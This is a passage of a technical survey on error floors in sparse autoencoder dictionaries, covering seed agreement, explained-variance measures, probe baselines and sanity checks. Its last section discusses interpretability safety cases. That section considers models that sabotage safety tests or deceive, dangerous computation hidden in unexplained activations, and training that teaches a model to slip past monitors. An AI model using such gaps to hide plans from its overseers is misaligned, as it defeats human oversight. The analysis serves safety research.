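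This share does not limit how much a dictionary can explain. Suppose the map predicts 70% of the variance in a second network's activations. A dictionary trained on that second network could still explain 80% or more, because it receives those activations directly. Later layers also compute with the other 30% as they do with the rest of the activation, so it is not noise in the network's computation. Like ceilings for groups of people, this method would treat individual differences as measurement error.

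Another option is to keep the network fixed and vary the input without changing its meaning. "The meeting starts at noon" and "The meeting begins at midday" would count as two presentations of one stimulus. Variance that depends on meaning would be the repeatable part, and variance that depends on wording would be "noise". But a network has to represent wording as well. For instance, some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found track the position in a sentence or promote words with a particular first letter. A dictionary that correctly captured this information would exceed the paraphrase ceiling.

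The result would also depend on how different the paraphrases are and which tokens one compares, since paraphrases may differ in length. It could still be a useful measure of how much an activation depends on meaning. Du and colleagues made a similar measurement in mice. They treated different crops of one texture photograph as repeated presentations of that texture, and interpreted the repeatable share as how much a neuron responds to the texture regardless of its details. They did not use it as a limit on how well a model could predict the neuron.

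### Dictionaries from different seeds

The third substitute keeps the network and inputs fixed and retrains the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Most pairs were either very similar or quite dissimilar, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary.

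By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

With seven more seeds for the Pythia SAE, an average of about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. The latents therefore differ greatly in reproducibility, and some may hardly ever reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law with a constant fits the decline in the unmatched share, as SAEs are added, much better than one without. The constant would mean that some latents are always unique to one seed, but its estimate is extrapolated from at most nine SAEs and has the same weaknesses as the constants in scaling curves.

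Latents without a counterpart can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An explanation generated from its examples scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active, yet its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but any one SAE seems to miss many interpretable latents that an SAE trained with another seed would have found.

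Several training choices affect the agreement:

- **Width.** Wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents.
- **Sparsity.** Allowing more active latents also lowers the shared fraction.
- **Training time.** Longer training raises it.
- **Architecture.** On GPT-2, SAEs with a penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

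Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs agree less with each other as they get wider, and that SAE latents are one useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the network uses. The trend with width is evidence against the hope that larger dictionaries converge on a single true set of features. But the SAEs of different widths were compared at the same number of training tokens. Wider SAEs need more training, and longer training increases agreement, so undertraining could explain part of the trend. Curved features could explain another part, because two SAEs might tile the same manifold with latents in different places and be counted as disagreeing even though both represent it.

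### What seed agreement measures

Agreement between latents differs from reconstruction error. Two SAEs can have the same FVU but share few latents, and identical SAEs can reconstruct badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proved an extreme case in which reconstruction is perfect but the dictionaries are almost unrelated. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes how an SAE functions from whether its features are reproducible.

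Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can give different codes. Suppose the latents point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and up to two can be active at once. The activation (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the first and third latents, each with strength 1. It is also 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so the TopK objective does not favour either. A penalty on total strength would favour the first code, which has a total of 2.0 instead of 2.4. This may be one reason why SAEs with the penalty agree more.

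Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses all the latents has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents. They also show that this can't happen if the reconstruction has nearly the same length as the code for the combinations of latents that occur in practice. This requires the latents in each combination to be nearly perpendicular. The three latents in the example don't meet this condition because the third has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the second.

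Nelson and colleagues treat stability between runs as a minimum requirement for finding a network's true features. If two runs disagree, at least one must have missed something or represented it differently. But stability doesn't guarantee that the features are correct, because the optimal SAE in Cui and colleagues' example gets two features wrong, and every seed that reached the optimum would make the same mistake.

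We can also compare the errors that SAEs trained with different seeds make on the same activation. Part of each error vector will be common to all the SAEs, and the rest will be specific to one. Averaging the reconstructions reduces only the specific part. Suppose two SAEs each have an FVU of 0.22 and the average of their reconstructions has an FVU of 0.19. If the specific parts are independent, averaging halves their contribution to the FVU, so they account for 0.06 of each SAE's original FVU and the common error accounts for 0.16.

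This is the closest equivalent to splitting a brain response into noise and signal, but the common error of 0.16 would not be a floor, because it includes every error that the training method consistently produces, such as those from shrinkage or the limits of a simple encoder. A better method could remove these. The figure could also be too low as an estimate for a single SAE, because the average of two reconstructions uses up to twice as many latents.

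Released dictionaries do not always allow such comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Researchers therefore cannot use the collection to measure how much its errors, or the constants fitted to them, would change with another seed.

### Floors and ceilings for probes

Noise can keep a score from reaching 100%, but so can an input that lacks the necessary information, even in a network without noise. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) builds on this point to interpret probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict a city's location, for example, the network may have something like a map, or the city's name may already indicate the location.

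Garg places each probe score between two reference points:

- The **floor** is the share of variance that the best predictor could explain from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as fragments of the city's name.
- The **ceiling** is the share that the best predictor could explain from everything the network receives.

The floor here is a score that a probe has to beat, unlike a dictionary's floor, which is the lowest error it can reach. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and Garg's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

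normalised score = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A noise ceiling depends on how much a response varies between repeated trials, whereas this ceiling depends on how well the target can be predicted from the available information. One minus this ceiling is the Bayes error of predicting the target from the full input.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer how much their true effects differ, which is not given in the input. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence. When Garg changed the data so that sampling error dominated, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after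 it, so the score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had become worse.

The headroom can shrink because the ceiling falls or because the floor rises. In this experiment, the ceiling fell because the input revealed less about the hidden differences. The floor would have risen if the target had instead stopped depending on those differences, because simple inputs would then have been enough to predict it.

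Garg also reassessed published probes of language models and of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The floors come from the input text or, for Othello, from which player placed each disc, ignoring flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 for Othello. It is unknown for the others, so Garg sets it to 1. The table shows some results. The score is accuracy for Othello and truth, and share of variance for locations.

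| Target of the probe | Floor | Probe score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations within New York City (Llama 2 70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | About 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |

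Accuracy for the black and white discs was 0.74, lower than that of a predictor that ignores flips. The same network represents the board very well when discs are labelled relative to the player whose turn it is. For the New York locations, the probe's score is within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so it provides no clear evidence of a map of the city. At world scale, however, probes recovered 63–77% of the headroom above a floor of 0.61.

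When the true relationship is unknown, the floor and ceiling are estimates. Garg fits several kinds of predictor and keeps the best, but a better predictor might raise either estimate. A floor or ceiling that is too low inflates the normalised score. The result also depends on which inputs count as simple, so Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe's score, or reporting results for several choices.

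The same approach could give dictionaries a more informative baseline. The ceiling for the activation itself is still 100%, because the full text determines it, but the floor could be the share of variance that the current token and its position predict. If that share were 40%, an SAE that explains 78% of the variance would recover 38 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 63%. The SAE would then have captured most of what context adds, but about half of its 78% could be predicted from the token and position alone.

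For a property that matters to an auditor, one could compare a probe on the SAE's code with a probe on the original activation. Suppose simple inputs predict 60% of the property's variance, the activation predicts 90% and the code predicts 75%. The code would have kept half of what the activation adds to the simple inputs, whatever the SAE's FVU. The best possible predictor could never do better with the code than with the activation, because the SAE computes the code from the activation. An actual probe could do better with the code, because a sparse code may make the same information easier for a simple probe to use.

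## Whether explained variance measures explanation

A floor on FVU would limit how closely dictionaries can reconstruct activations, but it would limit how well they explain a network only if a lower FVU reliably meant a better explanation. Tests have shown that this link can fail in several ways, starting with problems caused by the variance in FVU's denominator.

### One direction can hold almost all the variance

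In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first in the text. These massive activations hardly depend on the input, and they cause later layers to attend to the tokens where they occur. Deleting the weights that produce them can severely damage the model's predictions. An SAE can capture them easily because they lie mostly along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which the activations vary most.

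*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits FVU along this direction. If PC1 holds a share *w* of the variance, then:

total FVU = *w* × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − *w*) × (FVU outside PC1)

The SAEs in the study rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the formula becomes:

FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − *w*)

In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, the first principal component holds 99.888% of the variance. Sparse autoencoders there explained all but 0.037% of the total variance. All other directions together hold only 0.112%, so the autoencoders left a third of the variance in those directions unexplained.

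A fitted floor changes by the same factor. The study includes GPT-2 SAEs with 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents. Their total FVU was 0.0080, 0.0068 and 0.0059, and their FVU outside PC1 was 0.176, 0.149 and 0.131. The three-width formula for the constant in a scaling curve gives a floor of 0.4% of the total variance, or 9.5% of the variance outside PC1. Three narrow dictionaries aren't enough to establish either floor, but the choice of denominator alone changes the estimate more than twentyfold. It hardly changes the share of the error that looks permanent, which is a little over 70% for the widest dictionary with either denominator.

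The problem is severe in some public dictionaries and minor in others. The typical ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU was about 99 for the Qwen Scope dictionaries and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered the Qwen ratios to about 1.03. For the original Gemma Scope, the typical ratio was at most 1.05. A correction of that size would raise Engels and colleagues' fitted constant from 0.186 to at most about 0.195.

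The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between training methods. Whitening rescales activations before training so that all directions vary about equally. On Qwen, it lowered the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the total error by a factor of 2.4, so someone who looked only at total FVU would reject it.

### Different formulas under one name

To calculate FVU, some researchers compute a ratio for each activation or coordinate and then average the ratios, instead of dividing the average squared error by the variance.

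Massive activations make these choices matter much more. Suppose 999 of 1,000 activations have a squared distance of 1 from the mean, the last one has a squared distance of 9,001, and an SAE makes a squared error of 0.3 on each. The errors add up to 300 and the squared distances to 10,000, so the FVU is 3%. Averaging each activation's ratio of error to squared distance gives about 30%, as does leaving out the massive activation.

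Rescaling every activation to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, has a similar effect. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU is 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the rescaled ones. Their constants for GPT-4 also describe rescaled activations, so they can't be compared directly with constants fitted to activations that were not rescaled.

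### How much worse the model predicts

Since FVU measures only squared distance, a more direct test of a dictionary is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much the model's loss increases. The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token, in nats.

Many papers report this increase on a scale from 0% to 100%:

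loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. On this scale, Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. They consider the score misleading, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers added to it, so even a poor reconstruction gives a far lower loss.

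"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures reconstruction quality by how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction in place of the original activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An SAE can recover almost all of the loss, relative to zeroing the activation, and still have this effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.15, and zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10.3. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.15 then recovers 8.15 of 8.3 nats, or 98.2%.

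The compute scale gives a better sense of how much capability the reconstruction loses, but using it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for similar models. It also makes small differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Neither 98.2% nor 10% measures the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary explains.

For dictionaries of different widths at a fixed sparsity, Gao and colleagues found that the loss increase follows a power law in the reconstruction error. A floor on the error would therefore imply a floor on the loss increase, but the floor could make up a different share of each. In their law for GPT-4, the constant term makes up two-thirds of the error at 16.8 million latents and *k* = 32. If the loss increase were proportional to the square of the error, the constant would account for only 44% of the loss increase. The relationship between error and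 loss increase also holds only within one training method. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other designs did, and the relationship no longer held when *k* was changed after training.

Across models, FVU is a weak indicator of the effect on predictions. The table shows five of the nine models for which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports all three measures. Every SAE had 64 active latents.

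| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Loss increase (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |

A loss increase of 0.080 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.238 nats lowers it by 21%. Pythia-70M has the lowest FVU outside PC1 of the nine models but the second-largest loss increase. Across the nine models, the loss increase has a rank correlation of about −0.1 with total FVU and 0.15 with FVU outside PC1.

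Within a single model, the FVU outside PC1 is more informative than total explained variance. In one experiment, the researchers removed the PC1 component from the SAE's input and added it back to the output. For Qwen, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% and the loss increase by 44%, while total explained variance rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%. Whenever a massive activation occurred, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1.

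Average loss is also insensitive to rare features, so a small increase on ordinary text is weak evidence that a dictionary includes them. If a missing feature raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in ten million, it adds only 0.0000005 nats to the average, far too little to notice beside an increase of 0.08 nats.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A good score means more if a method without access to learned features would score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs for the random networks reconstructed activations about as well as those for the trained ones. A language model's explanations of the latents also predicted where they would be active about as accurately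 for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

Random networks still process real text, in which each word or concept is rare. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve this sparse structure, or even add to it. The SAE could then find real patterns that the network never learned. When they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector as a control, explanations did little better than chance, which suggests that the input matters.

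The latents themselves did differ. In the trained networks, latents at later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, latents at later layers still mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. The loss increase does not help distinguish the two cases, because a random network predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

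The same control could help interpret floors. If the errors of dictionaries for a trained and a random copy of a network levelled off at similar values, that level would be better evidence about the text and the architecture than about what the network had learned. If the error levelled off only for the trained copy, its learned representations would be a more plausible cause.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

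Researchers can also keep the trained network and prevent the dictionary from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents keep random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

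The baselines came close to matching fully trained SAEs on all four kinds of test, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of latent explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

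Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The result is strongest for the last three rows. For reconstruction, the gap looks small when measured as explained variance but larger when measured as error. The baseline leaves 21% of the variance unexplained and the trained SAE leaves 15%, so training removes 29% of the baseline's error.

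The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A unit-length latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost never that similar. Every latent can therefore learn a substantial part of a feature while satisfying the constraint.

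*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) makes a stricter comparison on non-language data, using vectors that each summarise a year of satellite images for a 10-metre square of land. It compares trained SAEs, with 1,024 latents and 16 active, against a baseline whose decoder is random and fully frozen. Learning the dictionary cut the unexplained variance from 22% to 2.7% for the 64-dimensional AlphaEarth vectors, an 88% reduction, and from 47% to 8.4% for the 128-dimensional Tessera vectors, an 82% reduction.

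Reconstruction can therefore show that a dictionary has learned something about its data. But Benson and colleagues found no such advantage for trained dictionaries over random ones in their main test of interpretability, which counted how many of 20 groups of map concepts, such as water or cropland, each latent matched. In the AlphaEarth comparison, 88% of the trained latents matched at most one group, as did 89% of the random ones. This is mostly because the latents are sparse. A mostly inactive latent has to be active on at least 30% of a group's pixels to match it, but the average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most latents match nothing, whatever their directions.

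The Earth and language results are hard to compare because the Earth vectors have far fewer dimensions, and 16 active latents equal a quarter of the dimensions in AlphaEarth. Learning may also help partly by making the directions easier for a simple encoder to use, even if they don't correspond to real concepts. A frozen decoder at the same width and sparsity is still a useful reference point for estimating a floor. If a trained dictionary's error levelled off near that of a random one, the training method would be a more likely cause than a limit in the activations.

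### When the right answer is known

On synthetic data, researchers choose the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features present in each. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and average sparsity.

When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents for a whole batch rather than for each input, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

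The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because Fletcher and colleagues' counting bound does not rule it out even for data with no features. Under that bound, any dictionary of this size could explain at most about 97% of the variance in structureless 100-dimensional noise.

Recovery rates have a weakness too, because they depend on a threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with three random seeds. At a standard threshold, 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds and missed with others. The average similarity between each feature and its best-matching latent changed by at most 0.0054 across seeds, so it is a more stable result to report than a count of recovered features.

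### The correct dictionary can have the higher error

Dictionaries can miss features, and minimising error can also favour wrong ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were present on average. They built an SAE with exactly the right directions and compared it with a trained one.

With 11 active latents, the SAE learned the correct features. With only 5, it mixed features that tended to occur together and reached a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88, which is 79% higher.

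A smaller example shows why. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. They appear together on 80% of inputs, and each appears alone on 10%. The table compares the correct dictionary with one that has a latent along the first feature and another halfway between the two features. Strengths cannot be negative. The error is given as a share of the activations' average squared length.

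| Active latents allowed | Correct dictionary | Mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.8% |

When only one latent is allowed to be active, the correct dictionary must drop a feature whenever both are present. The mixed dictionary reconstructs that common case exactly and makes an error only when the second feature appears alone. When two latents are allowed, the correct dictionary is better.

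Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when *k* is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Small changes that mix features reduce the error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In their experiments, raising *k* to the right value later in training did not fully correct the dictionary.

Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate this number from how much the latents' directions overlap, since latents that mix features point in more similar directions. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents. SAEs near that point were also best at detecting known concepts. For the Gemma layer, the overlap stayed low over a wide range, so this method is better at ruling out values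 that are too small than at finding the best one.

Most published scaling curves use far fewer than 200 active latents. Gao and colleagues' simplest case has 32, and Engels and colleagues' curve has about 60. Other layers and models may need different numbers, but if the true number for them is also near 200, these curves describe dictionaries that lower their error by mixing features. The curves' floor would then be below the lowest error that a dictionary of correct features could reach at the same sparsity.

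### Zero error with the wrong strengths

An SAE with the correct directions and enough latents can still produce the wrong code. Cui and colleagues studied networks that store features in opposite pairs or regular polygons, and derived the optimal SAE among those with no offsets and with weights shared between encoder and decoder. This SAE has the network's own feature directions, so any mistakes are in the strengths it assigns to the features.

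They also give a formula for the difference between the error that training minimises and the error in the features' strengths. Let **e** be the list of differences between the true strengths and the SAE's, and let **G** be the table of dot products between the feature directions, with its diagonal set to zero. For directions of length 1:

reconstruction error = (sum of squares of **e**) + **e**ᵀ**Ge**

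The last term sums the overlaps between features, weighted by the errors in their strengths. It is negative when two features with opposing directions both come out too weak, because their errors partly cancel in the reconstruction.

The table applies the formula to two of Cui and colleagues' examples, each with three features in two dimensions. The first is the opposite pair described earlier. In the second, the directions are 120 degrees apart.

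| | Opposite pair | Three directions 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 |
| SAE's strengths | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Squared error in strengths | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| Contribution of overlaps | −1.28 | −0.47 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.03 |

In the first example, the reconstruction is perfect even though the squared error in the strengths is 68% of their total squared size. Cui and colleagues improve recovery by replacing ordinary reconstruction error in training with a version that gives less weight to errors in coordinates where many features overlap.

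### Choosing a measure for a floor

The right measure depends on how the floor will be used. Reconstruction error is appropriate for deciding whether wider dictionaries or a new training method are worthwhile. Researchers should exclude directions that dominate the variance and report which tokens and formula they used. Fitting a second curve to frozen-decoder dictionaries of the same widths would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the directions. Repeating both fits at several values of *k*, including some near 200, would show whether the floor depends on a sparsity that forces features to mix.

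The loss increase is a better measure than FVU of whether a reconstruction can stand in for the original activation. A researcher could fit a scaling curve to it directly instead of converting a floor on FVU. The result should be in nats, with a compute equivalent where one is available. It should also be measured on the kind of text the replacement has to handle, because an average over general web text could hide a large increase on medical or legal questions.

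An auditor cannot use either measure to determine how many of a network's features are missing from the dictionary. To assess this, researchers can test a training method on synthetic activations with known features, then report the average similarity between each feature and its closest latent and the errors in estimated feature strength. The result applies to a real network only as far as the synthetic features resemble the real ones.

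## What an error floor would mean for safety plans

An error floor would hurt some safety plans much more than others. Dictionaries would leave part of every model unexplained however wide they became, which seems fatal for any plan that depends on explaining everything. The main plans do not set their targets in terms of reconstruction error, however, and a dangerous behaviour can be so rare that a dictionary with almost no error still misses it. Removing the floor would therefore not be enough to make these plans work.

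### Plans that need near-complete understanding

Enumerative safety is the most demanding plan. Researchers would list every feature a network can represent and check that none, alone or combined, produces dangerous behaviour. Elhage and colleagues proposed it as a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A complete list of features would support claims about everything the network can compute, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. The list might also expose problems nobody had thought to look for.

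Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why the usual tools of machine learning do not establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Those tools deal with average performance over a known distribution of inputs, whereas the claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Olah calls the plan highly speculative and sees a significant chance that it will not work.

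Anthropic's interpretability-based safety case requires less. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, published on an Anthropic blog in 2024, covers future models that might be able to sabotage their own safety tests. In one sketch, researchers use a dictionary to find "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them during deployment. If these features are active more than a handful of times, the company reverts to a weaker model. To check the method, one team trains models with hidden flaws and another tries to detect the flaws. The post is not official policy, and Grosse concedes that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

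*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that these features are hard to find, because dictionary training generally learns only features that occur in its data, and a feature of high concern should almost never occur in normal use. Researchers could collect activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour, or prompt the model to misbehave, but they would have to hope that the same features appear when the model misbehaves on its own. In a reply, a proponent of the sketch agrees that this is an open problem and suggests rules that combine features, such as raising an alarm when harmful intent is active and no active feature indicates that the thought belongs to a fictional character.

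In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He sets the company a goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He also writes that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion or more. That is about 3%, from dictionaries that explained at least 65% of the variance. The true share may be lower, because most latents in the widest dictionary were dead.

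Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. Gao admits that "full understanding" has no fully precise definition and may be impossible, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. One test replaces a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations and checks whether performance suffers. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps internal values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests.

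| Plan | What researchers must explain | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerative safety | Every feature | No agreed way to count the missing ones |
| Interpretability safety case | All features of high concern | Detection of deliberately planted flaws |
| Amodei's "brain scan" | Enough to reveal most problems | Share of problems detected |
| Gao's ambitious interpretability | The whole network | Performance when explanations replace internal values |

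A floor would affect Gao's tests most directly. An explanation written in terms of a dictionary's latents cannot restore what the latents leave out, so a floor on the loss increase would also limit the test score. A blue team looking for a planted flaw could still succeed with a poor dictionary that contained the right features.

### The argument from a floor

The case against certifying a model with a dictionary has three premises and a conclusion:

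1. Part of each activation stays unexplained, however good the dictionary is.
2. Dangerous computation could take place in that part.
3. An auditor cannot rule out what they cannot read.
4. So nobody can certify that the model is free of dangerous computation.

Nobody has established that the unexplained part is permanent, except for narrow classes of dictionary. But an auditor who has to decide this month, with 20% of the variance unexplained, faces the same problem whether next year's dictionary leaves 15% or 20%. A floor matters for the longer-term decision about whether to wait for better dictionaries.

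There is good evidence that the unexplained part can contain something important. Engels and colleagues found that the network uses both parts of the error roughly in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that larger SAEs capture concepts that were previously in the error terms. The error is also larger than the percentages suggest, because FVU uses squared lengths. The error vector is typically about 47% as long as the activation's distance from the mean when FVU is 22%, and 10% as long when FVU is 1%.

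Hiding an entire plan in the part of a model's activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained would be harder than hiding one concept. A model that sabotages a long software project presumably has to represent the code, the people checking it and the instructions it is violating. Many of these concepts are common enough for a dictionary to include, so an auditor might see part of the plan. Training could make complete concealment more likely, though. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, they reward any version of the behaviour that the monitor misses.

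Dangerous computation could also use features that the dictionary captures, so even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee that an auditor finds it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that features with harmless-sounding descriptions can influence deceptive behaviour. An auditor who looks only for alarming labels would miss these features.

The third premise has an exception, because developers could remove the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't explain. If they deployed the model with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activation, that layer's error could not affect the output. The model would perform worse, however. For a single layer of GPT-4, the drop was equivalent to losing 90% of the training compute. Replacing the activations at every layer would probably hurt performance much more, and auditors would still have to understand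 the latents. With this approach, a floor on the loss increase would permanently reduce the model's capability, but it would not leave a gap in the safety argument.

Otherwise, the conclusion holds if "certify" means "prove". Researchers have not met that standard even for small networks they thought they had explained. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic rules that includes adding hours on a clock. Researchers proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A 2024 study argued that it was incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete. The review recommends treating mechanistic findings as the best current explanation and never as sufficient evidence of safety by themselves.

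### Why average error misses rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a share *p* of tokens, and that on those tokens the dictionary makes an additional squared error *m*. With *V* for the variance of the activations, the behaviour adds this much to the average:

increase in FVU = *p* × *m* ÷ *V*

If the activations have typical lengths and the dictionary does no worse than guessing the mean, *m* is at most about *V*. Completely missing a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million therefore adds at most about one millionth to the FVU, for example raising it from 0.219 to 0.219001. If the missing features made up only 5% of the squared length on those tokens, the increase would be 20 times smaller. The increase can be much larger if the behaviour coincides with massive activations. If their squared distance from the mean were 10,000 times the average, missing the same behaviour could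 add as much as 1 percentage point.

Most evaluations would not include an example of a one-in-a-million behaviour. A random sample of 247,000 activations, the number Engels and colleagues used, has a 78% chance of containing none. It would take about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Yet a service that generated a billion tokens a day would produce about 1,000 examples daily. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that never appears in the test data, no sample of that data will contain the behaviour.

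A dictionary with a high average error can still be useful for auditing a model. It might leave 30% of the variance unexplained because it represents token positions badly, but capture every feature that matters for deception. An auditor could find it more useful than a dictionary that reconstructs all but one token in a million perfectly, even though its FVU would be far worse.

The average error limits how often large errors can occur. By Markov's inequality, the share of tokens with a squared error above *t* × *V* is at most FVU ÷ *t*. For the widest Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20, this guarantees only that at most 44% of tokens have a squared error above half the variance. Lowering that bound below one token in a million would require an FVU below 0.0000005. Even if the error had no floor and followed the single power law fitted to those dictionaries, reaching that FVU would take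 about 10⁶⁷ times as many latents.

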